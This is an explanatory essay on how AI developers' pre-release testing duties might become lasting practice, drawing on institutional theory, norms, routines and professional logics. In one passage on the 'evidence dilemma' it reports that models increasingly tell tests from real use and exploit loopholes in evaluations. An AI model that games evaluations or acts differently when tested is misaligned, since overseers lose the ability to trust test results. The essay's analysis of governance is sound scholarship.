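# How regulatory requirements on AI developers become lasting professional practice

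## What does it mean for a requirement to become entrenched?

The companies that train the most capable AI systems usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. They check, for example, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or could carry out a cyberattack with little human help. They do this testing under a requirement, which here means either a legal duty or a public pledge by the developer. In most places it is still a pledge. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties.

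Legislatures can repeal statutes, agencies can stop enforcing them, and companies can rewrite their own policies. If the laws and pledges behind pre-release testing disappeared tomorrow, engineers at one developer might still run the same tests on the next model, because the release schedule includes time for them, colleagues would object to a launch without results, and nobody has seriously considered doing it differently. Another developer might cut back its tests, or stop them the first time a rival announced a launch date. An inspector who visited both companies today could well find no difference between them.

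Only the first company's testing is entrenched. A practice is entrenched if it would largely continue after the directive behind it was withdrawn or no longer enforced. A directive is a requirement that holds because an identifiable issuer (a legislature, an agency or the company itself) set it, and that the issuer can change. The withdrawal test is to imagine the directive gone and work out how much of the practice would remain.

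### The companies, their documents and their outside testers

The duty to test falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws define these models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which explains how the developer tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The commitments often take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The promised responses vary considerably. In the versions they tabulated, OpenAI's "Critical"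 tier called for a halt to further development until safeguards met a set standard, while the second-highest score on Nvidia's scale called for a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader.

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report they write themselves on the model's capabilities, the tests and the safeguards. For most outsiders, it is the main source of information on the test results.

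Outside evaluators are organizations that test models they did not build. Some are public bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and some are private, such as the non-profit METR. Much of their access depends on what developers agree to give them. They are also not yet comparable to financial auditors, since Bengio and colleagues found no standardized external audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks.

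### Using the withdrawal test

Applying the test means imagining that all the directives behind a duty are gone at once, because a single duty may rest on several. If California repealed its statute on frontier AI, a developer that sells in Europe might keep testing its models because the European Union's AI Act still applied. The continued testing would then be evidence about the effect of European law and wouldn't show that the duty had become entrenched.

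"Testing" also covers several practices: running the tests, publishing the results, letting outsiders run their own tests, and holding back a model that does badly. Some of these burden a developer much more than others. A developer could keep running tests for years after it had stopped delaying any release because of them, and it would then be true but rather misleading to say that testing had become entrenched.

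There is no natural answer to how long a practice must continue to count as entrenched, but a few weeks is surely too short, since staff with contracts and half-finished work will carry on for a while out of inertia. A fairer trial would last through several model releases, at least one budget round and the departure of some of the people who set up the tests.

Developers would continue some testing even without the requirement, because they want to know what their products do and a model that fails in public loses customers. This testing passes the withdrawal test, but the requirement may not have caused it. To show that a requirement became entrenched, we need evidence that it changed what the developer did and that the change would last.

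Zucker (1987), reviewing institutional theories of organization, observed that earlier conceptions had been tautological because they made persistence part of the definition. Likewise, if "entrenched" means that a practice would persist, calling the practice entrenched cannot explain why it persists. The explanation has to come from something an observer could have seen beforehand. Zucker identified two elements that the theories shared: people encounter an institutionalized pattern as a rule-like fact outside themselves, and the pattern has a place in formal structures that do not depend on particular people. A release checklist that new staff follow without knowing who wrote it would have both.

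### Widespread, strictly enforced, hard to repeal

A practice can be universal without being durable. If every frontier developer tests its models because the same law requires it, repeal would remove that reason for all of them at once. The twelve frameworks of 2025 show diffusion, the spread of a practice across organizations, but they are weak evidence of durability, because a company can publish a framework under temporary pressure and later let it lapse. At least in principle, a practice can also be confined to one company yet so settled there that it would survive any change in the law.

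Strict enforcement produces high compliance, which looks like commitment. But while the penalties are in force, an observer can't easily separate the people who test because they fear a fine from those who would test anyway. Unenforced promises don't necessarily reveal commitment either. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies which found that fulfilment varied from one measure to another, so an unenforced pledge may be a settled habit in one part of a company and ignored in another.

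People confuse entrenchment with being hard to repeal partly because lawyers use the word in that sense. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) describe entrenchment as the ways in which incumbents insulate themselves and their favoured policies from the normal processes of democratic change. They argue that most scholarship had looked only at formal devices, such as the rules for repealing legislation or amending a constitution, and they add functional ones, such as enacting policies that strengthen one's political allies. Both kinds of device make a policy hard to change, whereas the withdrawal test concerns the work people do. A policy can be hard to change without the work being entrenched, and vice versa. For example, a statute that no majority can repeal may require testing that nobody takes seriously, while a company's own safety framework, which its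 management could delete at any time, may describe what the engineers would do anyway.

### What holds a practice in place

Institutional theory studies how rules, obligations and shared beliefs make social life stable. Institutional theorists who study organizations start by doubting that organizations adopt practices simply because the practices work. The best-known overview of the field is by the American sociologist W. Richard Scott. In 2014, Scott recalled in *My Own Book Review* that he had spent a fellowship year reading the literature of anthropology, economics, political science and sociology, and had concluded that most of the disagreements in it were about why people comply with rules. Some theorists held that people comply because it is in their interest, others that they feel a moral obligation, and others that they follow their idea of what other reasonable people would do in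 the same situation.

Scott called these three supports of social order the regulative, normative and cultural-cognitive "pillars". The table below roughly follows the comparison in Scott and Davis's textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, except for the examples in the last column, which are not theirs.

| Support | Why people comply | What an observer can look for | Pre-release testing |
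|---|---|---|---|
| Rules backed by sanctions (regulative) | To gain rewards or avoid penalties | Rules, laws, sanctions | The developer tests because a regulator could fine it |
| Shared obligations (normative) | They feel bound by what others expect of them | Certification, accreditation | Engineers would think badly of a team that skipped the tests |
| Taken-for-granted beliefs (cultural-cognitive) | No alternative seems sensible | Common beliefs, shared ways of acting | Nobody proposes releasing an untested model |

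The withdrawal test removes sanctions, so a practice that rests on them alone will fail. Of the three supports, Scott and Davis rank regulative elements as the easiest to design and alter but also the most superficial, while taken-for-granted beliefs are the hardest to shift. That suggests a practice is most likely to last when staff no longer think of it as a choice. However, the ranking is a textbook generalization, not a measured result about any one industry.

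The support for a requirement that begins as a law or a pledge may change over time. Scott writes that institutional frameworks relying mainly on regulative elements at the start might later operate more as normative and cultural-cognitive systems. He doesn't say in that essay how often this happens, how long it takes or what causes it.

Two objections to Scott's scheme matter here. One critic read it as forcing a choice of one support over the others. Scott answered that the three supports are analytic tools and that real institutions, especially robust ones, usually combine them. Pre-release testing probably combines them too, so withdrawing the requirement would weaken the practice but might not end it. Other sociologists objected to counting sanctions as a support, because obeying someone who can punish you is different from living inside a social fact. Scott agreed that the two differ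 but kept sanctions in, because leaving them out would have excluded most of the work by economists and political scientists. For present purposes the critics have a point, since conduct that ends when the penalties end was compliance and never became an institution in their stricter sense.

### Why developers come to look alike

A related theory explains how practices spread. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that once a set of organizations forms a recognizable field, the people who run them make them more alike even as they try to change them. In their account, three pressures cause this. Coercive pressure comes from those on whom an organization depends, above all the state. Imitative (mimetic) pressure arises when goals are unclear or the technology is poorly understood, and copying a respected competitor feels safer than working things out alone. Professional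 (normative) pressure comes through people who share a training and carry the same ideas of good work from one employer to the next.

*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case the two sociologists had observed at WNET, the largest public television station in the United States. WNET depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also called in consultants, who used the same few organizational models with client after client. They recommended replacing WNET's many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

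All three pressures plausibly act on frontier developers. Governments write laws, the science of testing is unsettled enough to make copying attractive, and researchers change employers. Bengio and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks cover similar risks, with slight variations, but differ in their tiers and in how they manage the risks. We can't tell from the resemblance alone which pressure produced it. All the companies in that comparison had signed the same voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which would produce similar documents even if no company imitated another.

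DiMaggio and Powell's theory explains why organizations become similar and doesn't directly address how long their practices last, but the source of a practice still affects its prospects. When a practice is adopted under coercion, organizations lose that reason to keep it once the coercion stops. A practice adopted by imitation may last as long as the company being copied keeps it up, and could disappear quickly if that company dropped it. Professional pressure looks like the most promising way to make a practice outlive its directive, because professionals take the practice with them when they change jobs. However, Scott and Davis note that early work in this tradition assumed too readily that organizations conform, when they can also compromise with, avoid, defy or try to manipulate the pressures on them.

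### Who has a stake in the answer

People who think pre-release testing prevents serious harm have reason to care whether it would survive a hostile legislature or a change of management. They also have reason to care whether staff would do it unobserved. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, according to Bengio and colleagues. A directive that staff follow only under inspection will therefore achieve little.

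People who distrust the requirements have as much reason to care whether they become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, while acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions". Testing shows why this worry is fair. They also report that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests that work well one year may therefore miss dangerous capabilities the next. If the tests have by then become standard practice among competent developers, staff may keep running them out of habit, and the public may still be reassured by them. Scott and Davis observe that organizations which conform to accepted ideas of proper procedure win public confidence even where the procedure brings no technical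 advantage.

The mechanism can entrench bad rules as easily as good ones, so for anyone who wants testing to last, it matters which part of it lasts. The expectation that a developer finds out what a model can do before releasing it could stay useful for decades, but a particular set of tests might stop being useful before the next model.

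## How do directives, norms, routines and professional logics differ?

An evaluator who checks whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon may have several reasons. The law may require the check, rival developers may expect it, the company's release checklist may include it, and she may think that nobody competent would approve a model without it. Which of these reasons moves her makes little difference day to day, but it matters when one of them disappears. A practice that would survive the repeal of a law might still end if a rival stopped testing.

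Her reasons correspond to four forms a requirement can take: a directive, a norm, a routine and a professional logic. These forms roughly match Scott's three supports. A directive relies mainly on sanctions, and a norm on what people expect of each other. Routines and professional logics both rely on what people take for granted. They differ in that a routine belongs to one organization, while members of an occupation carry a logic from one employer to the next.

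### Directives

For the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, obligation depends on a rule that people use as a standard, so that a breach gives them a reason to criticize and isn't just a sign that trouble will follow. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explained why a directive can't be understood simply as an order backed by a threat. If a gunman makes his victim hand over money, we would say that the victim was obliged to do it, but not that he had an obligation. A conscript who has bribed the officials has nothing to fear, but he still has an obligation to report for service.

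Hart called the rules that tell people what to do primary rules. Secondary rules are rules about those rules. Some identify which rules count as law. Others give a person or body the power to decide whether someone has broken a rule, or, in the case of "rules of change", to introduce new rules and remove old ones. To show what the rules of change add, Hart imagined a society without them, where nobody could deliberately create or remove a rule. Conduct once thought optional would slowly become habitual and then obligatory, and a rule would disappear only as people came to tolerate breaches and finally stopped noticing them.

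A testing duty is a directive because a legislature can end it on a date of its choosing. Directives vary in how easily they can be changed, since the rules of change may grant unrestricted power or set limits and a rigid procedure. A parliament may need several votes, whereas a company's management might rewrite its safety framework in one meeting.

Company pledges fit the category of directives a little awkwardly. Hart thought that promising also involves a simple power to create duties, because the person who promises binds himself. Ordinarily, only the recipient of the promise can release him from it. A developer that publishes a framework and keeps the right to revise it therefore gives the public something weaker than a promise. The framework is still a directive for the company's staff, who must follow it until management changes it.

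People can follow the same directive for different reasons. Hart distinguished those who accept a rule and use it to guide and judge conduct (the internal point of view) from those who follow it only because breaking it may bring unpleasant consequences. If a law requiring developers to test their models is repealed, the second group has no reason to continue testing. But people who accepted the rule may stop too. An engineer who tested her models only because she sincerely believes that companies ought to obey the law can stop with a clear conscience once the law no longer requires testing.

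### Norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a precise definition of a norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She considers a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P satisfies two conditions:

1. Each person knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
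2. Each person prefers to follow R in those situations, provided that she believes (a) that enough of P follow it and (b) that enough of P expect her to follow it.

Some people conform only if, in addition to the expectation in (b), they believe that the others want them to conform and may punish or reward them. "Enough" has no fixed value and may differ from person to person.

The word "provided" is essential to the definition. An evaluator who would go on testing even if every other developer stopped has a personal conviction, and it would be a mistake to count her as evidence of a norm. To distinguish the two, Bicchieri suggests asking someone who normally tells the truth whether he would continue if he found that everyone lied.

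Social norms matter most where people's interests conflict but they could all gain from cooperating. Bicchieri illustrates this with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose the two players are developers and cooperating means testing properly before a launch. With her payoffs, each gets 3 if both test and 1 if both skip the tests. If only one skips, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that cares only about these payoffs will skip the tests, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other skips.

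A norm follower instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual cheating second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. So a norm-following developer tests if it expects its rival to test, and skips testing if it expects its rival to skip. Either pattern can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what each company believes about the other. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what testing costs a real company.

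This makes norms hard to abolish deliberately, since no one has the authority to repeal them, but vulnerable to news of breaches. One well-known developer that visibly skips its tests could change what all the others expect. Most testing happens inside companies, though, and rivals see mainly what each one publishes, so breaches can go unnoticed. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour last longer because few people observe the breaches, but that they may decay very quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public. If that holds for AI developers, a testing norm could seem widely followed until a leak showed otherwise, and then collapse.

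### Routines

Routines can persist with much less attention from anyone than norms, which depend on what other people think. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter defined routines as regular and predictable patterns of behaviour in firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, recounts that Nelson and Winter gave routines three roles. They work like genes, since a firm's routines help determine whether it survives. They store the firm's know-how, which its staff retain by repeating the work. They also act as truces between people whose interests differ.

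The idea of a truce explains much about release testing. Safety staff generally want more time and product staff want less. Once they agree on, say, two weeks, neither side can reopen the question without risking a dispute over the rest of the schedule. The two-week period can then stay in place long after the original argument, even if both sides think it is the wrong length.

Researchers who watched people carry out routines found more variety than they expected. In 2003, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland proposed that a routine has two aspects. The "ostensive" aspect is the general idea of the routine, such as "we test for biological risk before launch". The "performative" aspect is what specific people do at specific times and places, such as three evaluators testing a particular model in a week when the grading software broke. A routine needs both, because people use the general idea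 to recognize and repeat the pattern, but nothing happens until they act. Feldman and colleagues warn against confusing the routine with the written procedure, which is separate from both aspects.

The distinction explains how a routine can change without an order from anyone. Each time people perform a routine, they meet circumstances that the general idea did not anticipate, so they adjust. In earlier fieldwork, Feldman found that people repair a routine that produces bad results, expand it when the results open up new opportunities, and strive to improve it when the results fall short of an ideal. Some of these adjustments then become part of how people understand the routine. For example, if every recent model gets full marks on a set of test questions, an evaluator might replace the questions with harder ones, and by the next launch people may treat those as the standard test. The same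 process can make testing worse. A team that drops the slowest part of a test under deadline pressure, and hears no complaint, may keep dropping it until newcomers don't know it existed.

Even detailed instructions leave room for judgment. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied an office procedure for filing in triplicate with seven clearly defined steps. According to Feldman and colleagues, the work quickly became complicated, and staff had to use practical sense to make it look, in the end, as if they had followed the sequence. At a Danish research laboratory, the directors worked around their university's hiring rules to recruit the people they wanted. Their efforts to satisfy both the university and the laboratory eventually changed how they envisioned the laboratory's work.

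A routine is work that people do with little fresh decision, in the sense that they no longer decide whether to do it. Staff who never ask whether to test a model may still make dozens of choices about how to test it. Nelson and Winter came to a similar view of the effort that routines involve. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), they and two co-authors treated routines as closely connected with important sources of change.

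### Professional logics

The sociologists Robert Alford and Roger Friedland introduced the term "institutional logic" in their 1985 book *Powers of Theory* and first set the idea out in full in a 1991 essay. There they argued that each major institution of Western society has a central logic, a set of practices and symbols that organizes life within it and that people can draw on and develop. Their list covered the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the nuclear family and Christianity. Patricia Thornton added the professions when she revised the list in 2004.

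In *Institutional logics*, Thornton and Ocasio (2008) presented the approach as a link between institutions and action. In their account, logics shape even rational and deliberate behaviour, and people and organizations play some part in changing those logics. A logic therefore influences how people deliberate, by affecting which facts they notice and which reasons sound sensible to them.

A professional logic is the set of assumptions that members of an occupation share about what good work is and who may judge it. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) reproduces a table of ideal types, or deliberately simplified models, that contrasts it with the logic of a corporation. In a profession, legitimacy comes from personal expertise, authority from the professional association, and identity from the quality of one's craft and one's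 reputation. In a corporation, legitimacy comes from the firm's market position, authority from top management, and identity from one's role in the hierarchy. An evaluator at an AI developer works in a corporation even if she also belongs to a profession, so she may have to choose between the two logics. Sarkar and Faik list risk assessment before deployment among the areas where organizations make such decisions about AI.

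Logics can change, but usually slowly. Thornton and Ocasio followed American higher-education publishing from 1958 to 1990, as it moved from a professional logic to a market logic. The shift altered how publishing houses replaced their chief executives. Within a single organization, the logic can change through recruitment. Tammar Zilber described an Israeli rape crisis centre where new members brought a different logic and reshaped the centre's practices to suit it. The same might happen at a company that hired many evaluators from universities, or in a safety team that took on many product engineers.

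### The four forms compared

| Form | What holds it in place | Who can change it | How fast | What a breach looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | A power to make rules, usually with penalties | The issuer, by its own procedure | On a chosen date, though agreement may take years | A violation, which someone with authority can declare and punish |
| Norm | Beliefs about what others do and expect | Nobody alone; it changes when enough people's expectations change | Usually slow to form, sometimes quick to collapse | Conduct that draws gossip, criticism or exclusion, often with a dispute about whether the norm applied |
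| Routine | Repetition, stored know-how and truces between groups | The people who perform it, and managers who redesign it | A little with each performance, abruptly in a reorganization | A missed step that someone has to repair or explain |
| Professional logic | Training, reputation and shared ideas of good work | Members of the occupation, including newcomers with other ideas | Often years or decades | Work that peers call incompetent even if it broke no rule |

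The speeds are rough judgements. The column on breaches is the easiest to use, since an observer can watch what happens after someone skips a test. If a lawyer contacts the company, a directive required the test. If no lawyer does but other evaluators stop taking the company's results seriously, the test was probably expected under a norm or a professional logic.

### One test under four kinds of support

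Suppose a developer has planned three weeks of dangerous-capability testing for a new model. A rival is about to launch, so an executive asks whether three days would be enough. Who can refuse, and on what grounds, depends on the form the requirement takes.

If the test is a statutory duty, the company's lawyer answers the question by reading the statute. A statute that requires "appropriate testing" without saying how much may well permit three days. One that specifies a method gives a clearer answer, but only about that method. A directive protects only what its text describes, for as long as the text is in force.

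If rivals expect the test, the executive will ask what they did before their own launches and whether they would notice if it took three days instead of three weeks. A three-day test would be embarrassing if every company published the length of its tests. If companies published only a statement that they had tested, the norm would do far more to preserve that statement than to preserve the three-week test. And if a respected competitor had just launched after three days of testing, what others do would no longer be a convincing reason to test for three weeks, although no law had changed.

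As a step in the release pipeline, the test is protected by more mundane obstacles. The launch form won't accept a blank field, the team has booked computing time for three weeks, and moving the date means renegotiating with several departments. These obstacles may keep the test in place even if nobody in the meeting can explain why it takes three weeks. They won't stop an executive with the authority to redesign the form, or evaluators who keep the step but quietly shorten the work.

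The evaluator who sees the test as part of competent work might say that three days is long enough to run automated questions but too short for biologists to try to extract dangerous help, so a clean result would mean very little. She would say the same at another company. She would also object to three weeks of outdated questions, which might satisfy both the lawyer and the requirements on the release form. But her authority comes from expertise, and the executive outranks her. The executive can launch against her advice unless others in her occupation back her, or leave when the company overrules her.

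The four forms preserve different parts of the test, and only the professional logic directly protects its quality. Evaluators who share a professional logic can also change the test when the science changes, while a duty to run a named test binds them to it until someone amends the duty. But they may share a mistaken idea of good testing, and their agreement would then make the mistake harder to see.

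### Cases that strain the scheme

A team that asks the same biological-risk questions before each launch has a routine, even if everyone on the team privately thinks the questions are useless. Feldman and colleagues point out that a routine is meant to accomplish a task, but not everyone involved necessarily wants the task accomplished. This routine might also pass the withdrawal test easily, since the team would keep asking the questions after a repeal.

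From outside, this team looks much like one that follows an unpopular norm. Bicchieri describes norms that most people dislike but everyone obeys, because each person takes the others' obedience as a sign of sincere belief. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An anonymous staff survey would help to distinguish the cases. If the team abandoned the practice after management published the results, mistaken beliefs about colleagues had been sustaining it. If the team kept running the questions because they were still required on the release form, the practice was a routine.

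Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even if nobody practises it, because people can be willing to follow a rule if others do, yet never be in a situation that requires it. Her example is the Ik, a starving community of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone to avoid having to share. Nobody broke the norm of reciprocity, and the effort they made to avoid situations where it applied is good evidence that it existed.

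A developer could treat testing in the same way. If everyone agrees that companies must test "new models" before "release", it can avoid testing its next model by calling it an update or offering it to selected customers as a preview. An observer who counted violations would find none. The withdrawal test is simple to apply here because there is no practice to continue. The norm still has some use, since critics can appeal to it and the company has to spend effort on the labels.

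A directive may also be too hard to repeal, perhaps because the legislature is deadlocked or repeal would be politically ruinous. Levinson and Sachs showed that incumbents sometimes arrange this on purpose. The duty remains a directive because an identifiable body has the legal power to end it, even if that body won't use the power for decades. Whether the testing itself is entrenched depends on why repeal is hard. If the obstacle is a stalled parliament, developers might stop testing the day after an unexpected repeal. If companies resist repeal because they have trained staff, signed contracts and built release schedules around the tests, much of the work would probably continue after repeal.

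A rule that nobody can repeal may still weaken. In Hart's imagined society, which has no way to change its rules deliberately, rules are lost only when people begin to tolerate breaches. Similarly, a regulator who can't get an outdated testing duty amended could first excuse minor failures and later stop looking for them, so the duty would weaken each year even though its text stayed the same.

### Do the forms overlap too much?

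Researchers have used these four labels loosely, and a sceptic could say that they all name one thing. Feldman and colleagues cite a classic definition of institutions as "stable, valued, recurring patterns of behavior", which would also fit many norms and routines. They defend the separate labels by arguing that each draws attention to different features of the same conduct. For routines, those features include the task, the sequence of actions and people's familiarity with it.

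That defence is fair, but a better one is that the forms lead to different predictions about when conduct will change. Repeal should end conduct that rests on a directive alone. News that rivals have stopped should end conduct that rests on a norm, and a redesigned pipeline should disrupt a routine. None of these changes need have much effect on an evaluator whose professional logic treats the test as part of competent work. Real practices usually rest on several forms at once, and Hart himself allowed that legal and moral pressure may support the same rule. This makes the forms harder to separate in a given company, but they are still distinct.

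The complaint about "logic" is stronger. Scholars have stretched the word to cover whole societies, single industries and groups within a firm. Sarkar and Faik mention an academic logic derived from the professional one, separate science and care logics in health, and logics for communities of place, users and firms. Berg Johansen and Waldorff (2015) reviewed empirical studies of logics and compared them on ten points, one of which was how each study defined a logic. Even Friedland (2012), a founder of the approach, wrote in a review of *The Institutional Logics Perspective*, by Thornton, Ocasio and Michael Lounsbury, that "I sometimes do not recognize my own understanding of these logics" in their version.

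In *The Typical Tools for the Job* (2006), Schneiberg and Clemens reviewed research that explains the behaviour of states and organizations by their wider surroundings. They found ample evidence that the surroundings matter, but did not consider it conclusive evidence that shared culture or ways of thinking produce the effect. Similar testing at every frontier developer would likewise be weak evidence of a professional logic, since customers or insurers could have demanded it.

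Sarkar and Faik partly answer this by describing three ways to identify a logic. An analyst can start with the ideal types and check which one best matches how a company assigns decisions. She can count phrases in its documents, treating "return on investment" as a sign of corporate logic and "fairness metrics" as a sign of professional logic. Or she can interview and observe people and derive the categories from what they say and do. Counting is the most objective method but probably the least informative, because a company can fill its reports with professional vocabulary for commercial reasons. Interviews get closer to how people reason but leave more to the analyst's interpretation.

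Schneiberg and Clemens recommend directly studying how people justify and contest alternatives, and which alternatives they can imagine. For release testing, a researcher could give the same flawed test report to evaluators at several developers, under different laws and management, and ask what is wrong with it. If the evaluators named the same faults for the same reasons, that would be decent evidence of a shared professional logic. If their answers followed company policy, the researcher would have found several corporate logics but no professional one. Until someone does such a study, claims that a professional logic sustains a safety practice deserve more doubt than claims about a statute, which anyone can look up.

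## By what steps does a practice come to be taken for granted?

Someone who joins a developer's evaluation team may assume that a biological-risk test belongs on the release checklist, even though a colleague once had to propose it, argue for the computing time and persuade a sceptical manager. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, tried to describe how a practice goes from being argued for to being assumed. They complained that researchers nearly always treated institutionalization as a yes-or-no matter, and proposed that practices reach different degrees of it through three processes: habitualization, objectification and sedimentation.

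The starting point comes from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who traced institutions back to habits that people develop to solve recurring problems. A habit shared by two colleagues starts to become an institution when people associate it with a type of person ("evaluators test the model before launch") rather than with those two, and when newcomers encounter it as an established fact.

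### From a local fix to a fact of life

Habitualization begins when an organization devises an arrangement to deal with a problem and writes it into its own policies. Several organizations may do this at about the same time, and some may look at what the others did, but they feel little need to copy because there is no agreement yet that the arrangement is useful. Tolbert and Zucker would predict adoption at this stage by asking whether the arrangement suits the organization technically and financially, and whether internal politics allow it. The arrangements vary a good deal between organizations and tend to be short-lived. Some last only as long as the person who runs them stays in the job. For example, testing models for biological risk is still at this stage if a researcher does it because she is worried about the risk and her manager lets her.

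In objectification, decision makers in many organizations come to agree that the arrangement is worth having, and more of them adopt it for that reason. They reach this agreement partly by watching each other. A company that sees a competitor try something and do well can learn from that trial, so adopting it takes fewer resources than inventing it did. Tolbert and Zucker compare this with economists' models in which people choose one after another and treat earlier choices as information. The more popular an option already is, the more likely the next person is to think it the best one, and the less weight she gives her own judgement.

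Although they don't say so, that comparison implies that if the tenth developer adopts a testing method mainly because nine others use it, the ten adoptions provide much less evidence about the method than they seem to. The agreement may be sincere and still rest on two or three early judgements that nobody has checked since.

The other source of agreement is what the literature calls champions, often a group with something to gain from the practice. A champion has to define a general problem, say which organizations suffer from it, and justify a particular arrangement as the solution. Examples of the arrangement working that doubters can inspect also help greatly. Champions' motives can be mixed. Many advocates of civil service rules for American city governments came from elite families that had lost their traditional access to local office to political machines dominated by immigrants.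 Sometimes the champions are an emerging occupation, such as the personnel managers who promoted formal hiring and appraisal procedures after the Second World War.

By the end of this process, adopters are so varied that the features of the early ones no longer predict who will adopt next, and the practice looks more alike everywhere. Tolbert and Zucker call this stage semi-institutionalization and warn that many practices that reach it turn out to be fads. They give the example of quality circles, small groups of workers who meet to solve production problems. Safety frameworks at frontier developers are probably at this stage too, since they have spread widely but few have had time to outlast the people who wrote them.

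Sedimentation takes time, as the practice spreads to virtually every organization considered a suitable adopter and survives as one generation of staff replaces another. Newcomers don't know how it started, so they take it for granted. In 1994, examples of fully institutionalized practices in the United States included university tenure, drinks service on flights and the office memo. Email has since replaced most memos. This fits the theory reasonably well, because Tolbert and Zucker expected a practice at this stage to give way only after a major shift that its opponents could exploit, such as a radical change in technology. Their example was the decline of health officers in schools after vaccines arrived.

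### What the last step requires

In their view, full institutionalization probably depends on three conditions together: relatively little resistance from opposing groups, continued promotion by advocates, and a strong positive correlation between the practice and the results people want. Resistance can come from outsiders as well as staff. In American radio, small broadcasters promoted alternatives to the established practices that put them at a disadvantage. Even without opponents, a practice may fade because nobody can show that it has any effect. Organizations then adopt a newer arrangement that promises the same benefits, at least if switching is cheap.

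Pre-release testing does poorly on the last condition. When a test for dangerous capabilities finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be bad. When no disaster follows a launch, nobody can tell how much the testing contributed. A test that catches crashes is much easier to defend, because everyone sees the crash and the repair. The best visible result for a safety test would be dangerous behaviour that evaluators found and engineers fixed before release, but a company may be reluctant to publicize it.

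Tolbert and Zucker allow that a practice with only a weak link to results may still come to be taken for granted if its advocates stay active. Testing would then need its advocates for longer than most business practices do, and would be more vulnerable if they left, lost their funding or turned to another cause.

### Spread and depth

Sedimentation in this sense requires both that nearly everyone has the practice and that it lasts. Jeannette Colyvas and Stefan Jonsson separated the two in *Ubiquity and Legitimacy* (2011). Their two-by-two table includes practices that have diffused without being institutionalized and practices that are institutionalized without having diffused. The examples below are not from their paper.

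| | Taken for granted where it exists | Still needs defending |
|---|---|---|
| **Widespread** | Tenure at American universities | Quality circles at the height of the fashion |
| **Confined to a few places** | A test that one developer's staff would never think of skipping | One worried researcher's own checks |

Colyvas and Jonsson use university patenting as their case. In the United States, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let universities keep the rights to inventions made with federal research money, and patenting and licensing offices became common. Counting those offices measures diffusion. Finding out whether patenting has become an ordinary part of science would require knowing whether researchers report inventions without being prompted and whether they still feel obliged to justify patenting to colleagues.

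Tolbert and Zucker's sequence leaves out the lower left cell. In their account, a practice spreads before it settles, so a habit deeply rooted in a single company would not count as fully institutionalized. Such a habit could still be entrenched, because the withdrawal test depends only on the columns.

Unfortunately, the rows are far easier to observe than the columns. Anyone can count published frameworks, but assessing the columns requires asking staff questions. Tolbert and Zucker suggest a survey that asks people how necessary they think a structure is for the organization to work efficiently, or how certain they are of their judgements. They expect its wording to be contentious.

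### When the law leaves no choice

All of this describes organizations that decide for themselves whether to adopt a practice. Tolbert and Zucker say their analysis applies best where decision makers have relatively high discretion. They advise testing institutional theory where no powerful body compels adoption by law or by withholding resources, or else comparing voluntary adoption with compelled adoption. They had made that comparison in an earlier study of civil service reform, which some states required of their cities and others did not. Zucker's 1987 review describes how the case for that reform changed. Its supporters first presented it as a cure for boss rule and corruption. Later they described it as something a modern, efficient government has to have, and once people describe a practice that way, the problem it was meant to solve hardly matters.

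A statute on AI testing would disrupt the sequence from the start. A developer that sets up a testing team because the law requires it may not have noticed any problem for the team to solve other than compliance. An undecided manager also couldn't learn much from the number of companies that test, because they would all have to test whatever they thought of it. The legislature would have done part of the champions' work by naming a problem and a remedy, but companies could comply without accepting its reasons.

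The last step might still happen under a mandate, because staff turn over just as they do without one. After some years, many evaluators will never have worked anywhere that released untested models. They may know as little about the statute that started the practice as they would about any other origin.

Theorists disagree about whether coercion helps or hinders a practice in coming to be taken for granted. The 1987 review distinguishes two approaches. One locates institutions in an organization's environment, above all in the state, and treats coercion as one of the main ways they become established. The other, which Zucker developed in her own research, locates them inside organizations and holds that sanctions tend to deinstitutionalize a practice, because threatening people reminds them that there is an attractive alternative.

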